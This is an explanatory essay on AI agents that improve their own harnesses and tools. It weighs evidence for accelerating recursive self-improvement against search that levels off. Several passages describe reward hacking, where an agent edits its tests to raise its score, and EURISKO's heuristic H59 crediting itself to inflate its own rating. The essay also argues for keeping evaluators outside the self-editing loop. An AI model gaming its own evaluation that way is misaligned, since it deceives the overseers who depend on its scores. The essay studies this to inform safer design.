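# AI Agents That Build Their Own Tools and Infrastructure: Evidence on Acceleration, Plateaus and Recursive Self-Improvement

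## How an AI agent can build its own tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command, until the task is finished or time runs out. Some agents also work on the software around them. They review records of their failed attempts, identify the missing tool, memory or check, write it, test it and keep it for later tasks. This practice can be called self-building, though researchers more often call such agents self-evolving or self-improving.

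Researchers disagree about how important self-building is. Some think it is the first stage of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. Others think it is a search with limited room for improvement, so gains soon level off. A third group considers it one input to a much larger development process, and expects that process to determine how fast AI improves. They disagree mostly about measurements, which take a few terms to explain.

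### Model, agent and harness

A model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face, in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to run a command, but other software has to run the command. Engineers call that software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. In the broad sense, a harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks.

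Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, began an experiment with a harness of just 49 lines in a single Python file. It contained a few sentences of standing instructions, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop. The loop called the model, ran the commands in its reply, and added the results to the conversation, stopping once a reply contained no command. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work the same way but add file search and editing, web access, background jobs, and commands for starting other agents.

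*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that in older machine-learning usage, a harness is the program that administers a test. Both senses are still in use, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results. An agent that rewrites its agent harness changes the tools it works with, while rewriting the evaluation harness changes how it is tested.

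Supporting infrastructure is a wider category than the harness. It includes tools, which are programs the model can call, and memory, which in many systems is a set of files. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) explains that files are useful because the logs, code changes and error messages from a long job outgrow the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. She recommends that the harness keep them on disk and let the model look up what it needs. The logs later provide evidence for repairs. The infrastructure also includes test runners, which execute the checks, and routing code, which sends each task to a suitable tool, model or helper agent.

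When a system also trains a model, its infrastructure includes the training code, where a small fault can do a lot of damage. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding experiment that limited each answer to 20,480 tokens (word fragments). In a sample of 700 answers, 56.1% broke off before the model had finished its reasoning. A stricter check caught 352 badly formed answers, all at least 18,000 tokens long. The model had been scoring zero because the limit cut its answers off. The repair raised the limit to at least 32,768 tokens, before anyone redesigned the reward based on the misleading scores.

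Most coding agents write code for other people, which does not by itself make them self-building. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts code as self-building only if the agent keeps it to support its later work, which excludes project code delivered for the current task. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) similarly require that a change come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour. Live-SWE-agent is a borderline case because it writes search and editing tools while repairing a software fault and reuses them mainly within that same repair.

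### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of diagnosing, proposing, building, testing, and keeping or rejecting. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 40 programming tasks and fails 12.

The improver, the agent or part of an agent that proposes and writes the changes, reads the transcripts of the 12 failures to diagnose them. In nine, the agent had run a command that returned thousands of lines, which filled its context window. These nine look like two separate problems because five ended in a timeout and four ended without the required output file. The other three failures have nothing in common. Runs can also fail in the same visible way for different reasons, so the system in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each failure with what the checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit was at work. It groups failures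 only if all three labels match.

Next, the improver proposes a remedy. It could add a line to the prompt asking the model to request less output. It could cut off long output, which is simple but loses the rest. Or it could save the full output to a file and show the model a preview and the file's location. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the choice between cutting and saving, and notes that a saved file may contain passwords or keys that nobody has blanked out. If the improver chooses the file, it writes an output trimmer of perhaps thirty lines of code. The trimmer saves any output longer than 200 lines to disk and shows the model the first 50 lines, the last 50 and the file's path.

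The evaluator is the test, benchmark or judge that decides whether a change stays. It now runs the 40 tasks again, and the number that pass rises from 28 to 35. Eight tasks that had failed now pass, and one that had passed now fails because the error message it depended on was in the middle of the output.

Part of that gain may be luck, since a model's answers vary between runs. If each of 40 tasks had a 70% chance of success, the number of passes would typically vary by about three with no change to the harness. Real test sets usually vary less, because many tasks almost always pass or almost always fail. Anthropic recommends several trials per task to account for this variation, though it considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes tend to have large effects.

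Whether the trimmer is kept depends on the acceptance rule. The simplest rule keeps any edit that raises the total number of passes. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule. They divide the tasks into two groups, show the improver evidence from only one, and count the passes in each group before and after the edit. They accept the edit only if the count falls in neither group and rises in at least one. If the eight newly solved tasks were all in the visible group and the newly broken one was in the hidden group, this rule would reject the trimmer despite a net gain of seven. In the next round, the improver might propose a version that also shows any line containing the word "error".

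Zhang and colleagues call their hidden group of tasks held-out, but its scores help to pick the winning versions, so it can't also serve as an independent final test. Held-out tasks in the strict sense play no part in choosing between versions. Xu set such tasks aside and never ran them while the harness was evolving. Xu's rule for accepting a new version was much looser, though. The version had to stay within a limit on added lines, change something besides the agent's notes, touch nothing outside the harness and complete a trial run with a mock model, but it didn't have to raise any score. Weak edits could therefore get through, and the next round's records offered a chance to catch them.

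AI systems have built similar trimmers in practice. Xu's 49-line harness had no limit on command output. Over five rounds, the model GPT-5.6 Sol developed it into a 430-line version that did. The improver in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also began trimming oversized output after written advice in the prompt had stopped helping.

### What may change and what stays fixed

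The invented round changed one piece of tool code. Experiments differ a good deal in how much they let the agent change, so similar results can mean different things. A third system, described in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starts with no tools and writes them as questions arrive.

| Experiment | What may change | What people hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions, tools and control settings at declared points in one harness file | Model weights, evaluator, acceptance rule |
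| Xu | Any file of the harness | Model weights, graders, the interface that calls the model and runs commands, the program that hands out tasks |
| Li and colleagues | The set of tools | Model weights, workflow, prompts and memory |

All three use a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change during the experiment. Any gain therefore comes from the harness or from chance. Changing the weights as well might bring larger gains, but it would be harder to identify their source.

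The improver can be a separate agent, often with a stronger model, or the same agent in a second role. In Xu's system, the model that solves the tasks also edits the harness, and it uses the same version of the harness for both jobs. An output trimmer built for programming tasks therefore also helps the agent read its own long logs when it looks for the next repair. Better tools can make the agent better at improving the harness, though the arrangement does not show by how much.

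*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system changes from one version to the next with the formula Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ), where X is whatever the system modifies, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts the versions. X can keep getting better while the improver stays as people wrote it. The process is recursive only if the improver also changes, and it is recursive self-improvement only if the new improver is better at producing gains. The paper counts evaluation and selection as part of the improver's job. Treating the evaluator separately is more useful, because an agent that can alter its tests can raise its score without doing the task any better, which is a form of reward hacking. Weng argues that the evaluator and the permission controls should probably sit outside the loop, backed by held-out tests, audits of the records and human review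 at important points.

### Acceleration, plateau and stabilisation

The ratio r of each round's gain to the previous round's gain is a simple way to describe where a series of rounds is heading. In this example, the first round brings 10 points.

With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. After n rounds they total 10 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), which approaches but never exceeds 20 points. With r = 1, every round adds 10 points. With r = 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they total about 260 points after ten rounds.

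Acceleration means the ratio stays above 1 for several rounds in a row. A plateau is a series of rounds with little or no measured gain. A ratio below 1 leads to a plateau even though each round still helps. At r = 0.5, the fifth round adds about 0.6 points, which is too few for most agent tests to detect.

Applying this to real scores takes some care. On a test marked out of 100, an agent cannot gain 260 points. If it started at zero with r = 1.2, it would reach 99 after six rounds and then appear to stall, so a flat curve near the top of a test may reflect the test more than the agent. The result also depends on whether progress is measured by round or by calendar time. If every round brings 10 points but takes half as long as the round before, r is 1 per round, but progress accelerates over calendar time. The ratio of two noisy gains is also noisier than either gain. Measured gains of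 10 and then 8 points, each uncertain by 4, are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 2, so two or three rounds will rarely be enough to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Stabilisation is the point at which the set of tools, rather than the score, stops growing and the agent mostly prunes or maintains the tools it has. Li and colleagues ran their agent through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and it wrote only 97 tools. When they carried those tools over to other tests, the agent wrote no new ones on two of them, a science test and a web-research test. It scored 80.2 on the science questions, against 76.5 when it started with no tools, and 60.6 against 59.7 on web research. The 0.9-point gain on web research could easily be luck, so the 3.7-point gain on science is more interesting. A finished toolset can evidently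 still help with new work, and scores can also rise because the agent repairs a tool it already has, as when it changes the trimmer to show error lines.

Whether the set of tools stabilises also depends on the type of work. Late in the exam, between roughly questions 2,000 and 2,400, the questions shifted from mostly mathematics to social science and other subjects, and the agent began writing many new tools again. The total is also low partly because the system merges tools that do similar jobs after each batch of questions.

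### From proof to testing

The idea that a machine might improve itself is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, organism.earth) and thought it would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

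Good's argument gives a reason to expect a next improvement, but it doesn't establish how large that improvement will be. His premises hold if each machine designs a slightly better successor, whether r is 0.5, where the total gain has a ceiling, or 1.2. In calling the result an "explosion", Good assumes the higher ratio. His machine also starts out better than people at everything, whereas today's self-building agents start with uneven abilities and a narrow job, so their early gains are weak evidence for or against his argument.

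*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a fully rigorous self-improver. The machine runs two programs in parallel. One interacts with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine's own code, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known of the environment and a measure of future success. The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that switching to the new code now is expected to bring more success than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes the option to continue searching for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. The rewrite may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

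However, the machine must pass over every improvement that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many of the proofs that do exist. A Gödel machine could not install even the output trimmer, because it would need axioms from which it could derive how a language model responds to shortened text, and nobody has such axioms.

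Practical systems therefore test their changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose coding agents rewrite their own code, kept Schmidhuber's aim but replaced the proof with scores on coding benchmarks. A proof would have held for every situation that the axioms describe, whereas a score covers only the benchmark's tasks on the runs completed. An agent that selects its changes by score will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

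## The case that self-building is the first stage of recursive self-improvement

Some researchers think that changes checked only by tests are enough to start recursive self-improvement. They expect it to come from agents taking over more and more of the work of improving agents, rather than from a single clever tool. Agents would begin with the harness, because it is the easiest part to change, and the gains would reach the models later.

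### Why the harness would come first

Weng recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2008 for a loop in which an AI uses its current intelligence to improve the cognitive machinery that produces that intelligence. In a language model, the obvious candidate for that machinery is the weights. Weng also counts improvements that a model makes to the training pipeline or the deployment system, provided they lead to a better successor. She includes the deployment system because the layer between the raw model and the outside world seems to her to matter as much as the model's intelligence.

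On this broader reading, an agent that repairs its own harness is already working on part of the machinery, but this follows from the wider definition and settles little. Weng's forecast is more informative. She doubts that the process will start with a model rewriting its own weights. She expects harness engineering to become work on the machinery that finds better answers, with general mechanisms replacing hand-written rules. Mature harnesses would then let agents do research on the models themselves, and smarter models would in turn keep the harness from becoming too complex.

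Her case rests largely on the fact that a harness is code. A program can express prompts, tool calls, helper agents, memory and control flow together, so a model that edits the program can try many more designs than one that edits only prompts. Coding agents already have the skills to do this, and they can check whether a change helped where an automatic test exists. Changing a model's weights is harder. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, note that such agents could in principle rewrite their training scripts and train a new model, but they left this for later because training takes so much computing power and would add so much complexity.

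Weng also sees a progression in what researchers have let software optimise so far, roughly from prompts to structured context, workflows, harness code and finally the optimiser's own code. In one of her examples, Agentic Context Engineering, a model adds lessons to an agent's list of short notes, but people wrote the rules for updating the list. A later system, Meta Context Engineering, also lets an agent revise the method of managing context. The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, gives an improver program its own code to improve and scores the improver by how well it improves other programs.

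Handing over these decisions helps only if the model makes them well. The Self-Taught Optimizer's results improved from round to round with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive structure is not enough without a capable model.

Weng thinks models may eventually absorb many harness improvements and do unprompted what the harness once made them do. She compares this to prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to get better answers. Manual tricks mattered less once models got better at following instructions and reasoning, but people still had to specify the goal, the constraints, the context and how to judge the result. She likewise expects the harness's interface to outside context and tools to remain. In the output trimmer example, a later model might learn to ask for less output, which would make a line in the prompt redundant,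 but it would still need a program to run the command and a disk to hold the log. She also thinks context management should become part of core intelligence, as memory is in people, instead of staying in the surrounding software.

A harness can therefore stop growing, or even shrink, while the system improves. If the next model has learned the habit that a tool used to enforce, deleting the tool is a sign of progress that an observer who counted only tools would miss.

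The step from mature harnesses to research on models is the weakest part of the forecast. Agents already edit harnesses, which supports Weng's claim about what comes first. But harness editing is a first *stage* only if the later stages depend on it. Automated AI research might arrive simply because models get better, and might then work almost as well with a plain 49-line harness like the one Xu started from. Weng acknowledges that it is hard to forecast how much recursive self-improvement will rely on harness engineering. She also notes that current loops work best where the score is objective, whereas research taste, novelty and long-term scientific value are much harder to measure. Her case would be much stronger if someone showed that agents with self-built harnesses find improvements to models that the same agents miss with a plain one.

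### The coding argument

None of this explains why an agent should get better at improving itself as it goes along. A group around the researchers Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune has an argument for that. As Zhang and colleagues present it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from its model, an agent's design consists of code, including its prompts, tools and workflow.
2. Changing the design is therefore a coding task.
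3. A higher score on coding benchmarks indicates greater coding ability.
4. Greater coding ability makes an agent better at the particular coding task of changing itself.
5. So an agent that improves on coding benchmarks also becomes better at producing its next version.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as the coding task of modifying the agent's own components, excluding the model and the process that chooses which agents to develop further. They describe the remaining steps as a "key assumption" that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding, and hence better self-modification. Step 3 can fail through luck or reward hacking, but better tests can reduce both. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which an agent's scores on other people's software cannot establish.

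There is still good reason to believe it. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks in their experiments, asks agents to change existing software to fix a stated problem. An agent has to navigate a repository, understand how functions in different files interact, and spot small errors in convoluted code. The agent's own harness is also a repository with faults, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should be able to apply much of that skill to itself.

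The match is incomplete, however, because a benchmark task comes with a description of the problem, whereas an agent working on itself has to find the problem first. Better coding would produce a cleaner output trimmer, but it would not obviously help the agent notice that five timeouts and four missing files had the same cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine separates diagnosis from coding. It analyses the agent's logs to propose one new feature, then gives the agent that proposal as a problem statement, much like a benchmark task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people designed the procedure for generating these proposals and that the agent cannot change it. Better coding therefore improves how the agent carries out repairs, but not the procedure for choosing them.

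The argument also does not establish the size of the effect. An agent with successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points could be getting better at self-modification the whole time, if the difficulty of finding useful changes is growing faster than its skill. Falling gains therefore would not refute the coding argument. Rising gains would not prove it either, since the agent might have found an easy repair late. A more direct test would be to give an early agent and a late one the same budget to improve the same starting agent, and compare the results.

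Such a search can get stuck on a decent design that every small change seems to make worse. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with an archive of earlier agents from which new versions can descend. The archive keeps any agent that still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is mediocre, and each one has some chance of becoming a parent. A feature that doesn't help at first may make a much later improvement possible. They have in mind the way new tools and discoveries in science lead to more discoveries. The archive makes the search more likely to escape a dead end, but it cannot ensure that there is always something better to find.

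### Making the improver editable

The coding argument works only where solving the task and modifying the agent require the same skills. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give poetry as a counterexample. An agent that learns to write better poems does not thereby learn to edit its own code. Selecting agents for their poems might improve the poems for a while, but it would not make the agents better at finding the next improvement.

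A separate, fixed improver could do the editing instead, but its design would limit what the agent could become. Adding another agent to improve the improver would only move the problem up a level, because that agent would be fixed too, as would any agent added above it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by combining the agent that solves the tasks and the agent that writes the changes in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The agent that writes the changes can edit any of the code, including its own, so self-modification could improve directly rather than only as a by-product of better task performance. For instance, the agent could give itself a record of which earlier changes had helped, which would be useful whatever the task was.

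Python can express any computation, so in principle a hyperagent could turn itself into any computable improver, but it still has to find the good designs. Parent selection helps with this only indirectly. Agents are more likely to become parents if they have high task scores or few working offspring. If an edit improves how an agent diagnoses failures but leaves its task-solving code alone, the agent's own score doesn't change. The benefit appears only when the agent's descendants score better, and by then there have been other edits, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

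The case therefore depends mostly on the premise that selection by task score will, over enough generations, also favour better improvers. To support this premise, researchers would have to show that an improver from late in a run produces larger gains than the original one from the same starting point, preferably on a kind of task that is new to both. Zhang and colleagues report such comparisons and find that improvers do get better, but they caution that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

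In their main experiments, the model, tasks, parent selection and evaluation all stay fixed. They see the last three as limits on how far the process can go, and want later systems to change some of them. But they acknowledge that keeping parent selection and evaluation fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable. Changing the evaluation would go against Weng's advice to keep the evaluator outside the loop.

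### Harness traces as training data

A loop that edits only the harness does not change the model's weights. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gains could still reach the weights through training data. Each agent run leaves a trace, which records the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. A better harness organises the work better, so the traces are of higher quality than anything the same model could produce alone, and developers can use them to train the next model. Lee and colleagues think users could supply many of these traces, because users can adapt their own harnesses to the tasks they do every day, while a company's built-in harness has to suit everyone and is expensive to revise constantly.

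A model can learn from its own work because a trace also contains test results and error messages from outside the model, and developers can discard the runs that failed. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small model this way. The model attempts a set of training tasks under a new harness, a checker picks out the successful runs, and the researchers continue training the model on those runs, which is called fine-tuning. This is one way the habits that a harness enforces could become part of the model itself, as Weng expects.

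Failed runs can be useful too. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose running the same model on the same task under many different harnesses and keeping all the results. If one harness leads to a working repair and another to a repair that fixes the reported fault but breaks something else, a model can be trained on both to recognise the difference. A harness that produces worse results can therefore still contribute to the next model, and so can a round of changes that raises no score.

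In the cycle Fan and Huang call "build, update, rebuild", developers build harnesses for the current model, update the model with the resulting data, and then rebuild the harnesses for the updated model. They consider rebuilding the harnesses essential to the recursion, because the best harness for the old model may not be the best for the new one. For example, a model that has learned to recover from errors may do better without a tool that used to intervene. Training on traces from a single harness carries the opposite risk, since the model may come to depend too heavily on that harness's particular tools and its conventions for when to stop. Su and colleagues call a poor fit between model and harness a "brain-body mismatch". In one of their examples, the model writes its tool calls in XML but the new harness accepts only JSON, so the harness rejects calls that are otherwise correct.

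For this to work, the first requirement is that traces from a better harness make better training material. Lee and colleagues did not test that. They worked on the first half of the loop, keeping the model, the evaluator and the program that revises the harness fixed, and their judges compared finished reports, figures and code. A better report suggests a better trace, but only training a model on the trace would show whether it is better training material. They call their method recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for any process that updates a reusable part of a system with evidence from the system's own earlier runs, which would include the output trimmer after one round.

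Training a better model is still not enough to complete the loop. Su and colleagues trained a model that got better at its tasks, but a separate agent with fixed weights wrote the harnesses and decided which earlier versions of the model to build on. Weng has a similar reservation about Autodata, a system in which agents write problems to train a weak model while the strong model stays unchanged. She considers this closer to distillation, where a weaker model learns from a stronger one, than to recursive self-improvement.

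The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the newly trained model will be better at building the next harness. A laboratory could test this by training its main coding model on traces from its own agents and then using that model to improve the harness. This loop would complete only one cycle for each new model the laboratory trained, however many times its agents edited the harness in between.

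## The case that self-building is bounded search that levels off

Agents can change their harness, but the model's weights stay the same until a new model is trained. Sceptics think most self-building experiments show only what agents can do with fixed weights. In their view, the agent searches a space whose limits people have set, finds the easy gains first and then runs out. Repeating the search is optimisation, and it becomes recursion only if the search process itself improves.

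### The fixed-space argument

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave an early version of the argument in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983). He imagined a program that forms theories of physics by experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's laws. It might restate those laws in another mathematical form, but however many experiments it ran, it would never discover relativity, because the simulator does not include relativistic effects and the program would be "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined".

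For a self-building agent, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent can change only certain parts of its software, and the same frozen model has to run whatever it builds.
2. A fixed evaluator scores the results, so there is a best score that any version within reach can get.
3. The improver does not get better at finding changes.
4. Large, obvious gains tend to come early, and the agent can make each repair only once.

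It follows that the gains shrink from round to round as the score approaches a ceiling.

Improvement has a ceiling because the agent can change only certain things and the evaluator is fixed. This is a weak conclusion, since the space of possible harnesses is enormous and a search could go on for years without coming near the best one. Whether improvement levels off depends on the improver itself not changing.

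An invented example shows why the gains level off. Suppose a harness needs 13 repairs. Three are easy, worth 4 points each, and the agent has a 50% chance of finding each one in any round. The other ten are hard, worth 2 points each, with a 5% chance. The expected gain in the first round is 3 × 4 × 0.5 + 10 × 2 × 0.05, or 7 points. Each repair can be made only once, so the expected gains in the next four rounds fall to about 4.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2. After five rounds the agent is expected to have gained about 16 of the 32 available points, and most of what remains is hard to find.

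In general, a repair worth g points with a chance p of being found in each round adds g × p × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ points on average in round k. That amount falls every round for every repair, so no mixture of repairs can produce acceleration while the chances stay the same. In the example, the ratio of each gain to the previous one rises from 0.56 to 0.74 because hard repairs make up more and more of what is left, but it can never reach 1. An observer who saw only the rising ratio might mistake a slowing search for an accelerating one.

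The example also assumes that no repair makes another one easier to find. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### Which systems meet the premises

Li and colleagues' Yunjue agent fits the argument well. Only its set of tools could change, so its procedure for writing tools stayed the same from the first exam question to the last.

Autoresearch, an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Philipp Schmid describes in the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also fits this pattern. An agent proposes a change to the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error on separate validation text falls. About 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that transferred, and together they cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. But the changes improved only the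 small model's training code, so the agent was no better at finding improvements afterwards.

Xu's system and *Hyperagents* kept the evaluator fixed but changed the improver, which the argument assumes is also fixed. They may still level off, but the argument gives reason to expect this only if the changes to the improver help too little to make up for repairs becoming harder to find.

Google's AlphaEvolve is harder to classify as bounded search. It alters programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. Schmid reports that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's older method. It also sped up a kernel, a low-level routine used to train Google's Gemini models, by 23%. Schmid sees this as a small version of the recursive loop, because a model improves the code that trains the model. Faster training does not by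 itself make the next model better at searching, but it could let the system move beyond the fixed search space.

The test also affects how close the ceiling is. In another of Schmid's examples, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing working on the harness around the model Kimi K3. The model then solved 79 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, up from 69. Ten tasks remained, so another gain of the same size would have reached the maximum score. Training time has no maximum score, so an agent could keep reducing it long after a benchmark score could no longer rise.

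### Who decides what counts as better

Schmid puts more weight on the evaluator than on the size of the search space. Drawing on a survey, Schmid writes that agents can edit a prompt, a tool, a skill or a piece of harness code, but "can't redefine success". People set the objective and keep the real score hidden. Schmid therefore classes today's loops, including *Hyperagents*, as bounded, and thinks recursive self-improvement would require the system to strengthen its own evaluator, so that the agent would face a harder test each round and still be unable to cheat.

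The bound is partly deliberate. Schmid considers reward hacking the default behavior of any system asked to raise a metric, and for now wants a separate party to control the evaluation.

Requiring a harder test each round is stricter than the usual definition of recursive self-improvement, which Schmid also gives. An agent that found useful changes twice as fast after ten rounds would meet the usual definition even if the test stayed the same. A fixed test limits measured gains, but the agent may still get better at finding improvements before it reaches that limit.

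A test can get harder even when its rules stay fixed. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes DeepMind's AlphaZero as a loop inside a closed sandbox. People fixed the rules, the reward and the training procedure, and the program learned go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its opponent therefore improved whenever it did, while the definition of a win stayed the same. Few kinds of work outside games have a measure of success that is as hard to cheat.

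Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion than either side in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They argue that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and they set separate criteria for task gains, keeping existing abilities and better ways of making updates. They compared studies by whether each used independent tests, controlled the resources spent, checked transfer to other tasks and ran several rounds. They found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that the studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

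Only part of this supports the sceptics. One of their premises is that the improver stays fixed, which is no longer true of a system that has improved how it makes updates. A lack of proof that progress accelerates also doesn't show that it levels off, because a short, noisy series of rounds can fail to show either. Wen and colleagues identify interaction between updates as one constraint, and this does favour the sceptics. If a new repair breaks an old one, as the output trimmer broke a task that had passed, gains will fade faster than in the example with 13 independent repairs.

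### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

The sceptics also have a precedent. In 1976 Lenat built AM, a program that explored mathematics with a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM could invent mathematical concepts but not powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to do both. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics (Lenat, 1983).

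EURISKO became known for winning a national tournament of the wargame Traveller in 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun, which the game's designers had calculated was the best kind of fleet. EURISKO simulated battles between varied fleets, drew general rules from the results and used them to design the next fleets. It arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles.

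Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board and did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but EURISKO won again. One of its general heuristics, to choose values that are nearly but not quite extreme, still applied under the new rules.

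Lenat typed in 146 concepts to describe the game to EURISKO, then reviewed its runs after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and thought neither could have won without the other.

EURISKO scored each of its heuristics on how useful it had been, up to a maximum of 1,000. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon reached 999, though Lenat could not see what was so good about it. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture. Because the rules could edit all of the program's code, including any safeguard, Lenat finally put a small part of the code where they could not change it. Schmid and Weng recommend the same separation some forty years later.

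Progress then slowed in several places. EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller and merged its shrinking list of tasks for the game into its list for games in general. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left few easy discoveries in such an old field, though the rigid way the program stored its mathematics might also have been a cause. Attempts to let EURISKO change its own control code always resulted in bugs.

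Lenat's main explanation in 1983 was the way heuristics were represented. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, where a small change to one mathematical definition often gives another sensible one. Heuristics were long blocks of code, and a small change usually ruined them. Lenat's group split them into many labelled fields, which cut the average block from 60 lines to 3. Useful new heuristics then began to appear again. EURISKO sometimes defined new fields itself.

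Lenat and Feigenbaum later gave a different explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They blamed how little knowledge the programs started with, and compared the programs to a campfire too small and isolated to set nearby trees alight. They expected learning to accelerate once a program knew enough. Lenat had by then begun Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he half-jokingly predicted that Cyc would start to learn mostly by itself on 1 September 1994, but it had not done so by that date.

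Other researchers drew different lessons. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) treated discovery as a cycle in which a program keeps defining new vocabularies, rather than as search alone. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich thought the causes were unknown, and called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain where it succeeded and where it failed. Such studies may now be possible, since White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports finding both programs in public archives.

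These readings lead to opposite expectations for today's agents. If EURISKO stalled because it knew too little, its slowdown is a poor guide to how they will perform, since a language model trained on enormous amounts of text starts with much of the knowledge EURISKO lacked. If it stalled because a fixed set of rules contains only so many loopholes, more knowledge would just help an agent find them sooner. Lenat's papers cannot settle this because they report no run in which only the knowledge or only the representation differed. H59 is a more useful precedent because any system that can edit its own scoring is open to the same trick.

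### How a search could reopen

The main reply to the sceptics is that a new tool can enlarge the search space in practice. It changes what the agent is likely to find, even though it adds nothing to what a Python harness could contain in principle. The shorter fields in EURISKO changed which heuristics it was likely to find, and an output trimmer could do the same for repairs by making long logs readable.

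In the example with 13 repairs, suppose the agent builds such a trimmer after the fifth round, and this raises its chance of finding each hard repair from 5% to 20%. The expected gain in the sixth round is then about 3.3 points instead of 1.0. It falls to 2.6 and 2.0 in the next two rounds, and the total still cannot exceed 32 points. A tool that opened up new tasks, such as a way to read images, could also raise that limit. But one tool brings only one burst of progress, so gains can keep growing only if each burst produces a tool that brings a larger one.

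To support the reply, researchers could make two copies of a stalled agent, giving one a tool that the agent wrote itself and the other a much larger budget but no tool. If the copy without the tool eventually finds the same repairs, the tool made the search faster but did not expand what it could find. The experiment would also have to show a benefit from new tools several times in a row, with each tool leading to at least as much progress as the one before. Otherwise the result would be consistent with a search that levels off a little later.

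Another reply is that, outside experiments, agents don't keep the same underlying model for long. A newer model may start from a higher score and find changes that its predecessor missed, so progress would resume after each release. Sceptics can accept this, because the gains from each model may still level off, and the pace over the years would depend on how often better models arrive.

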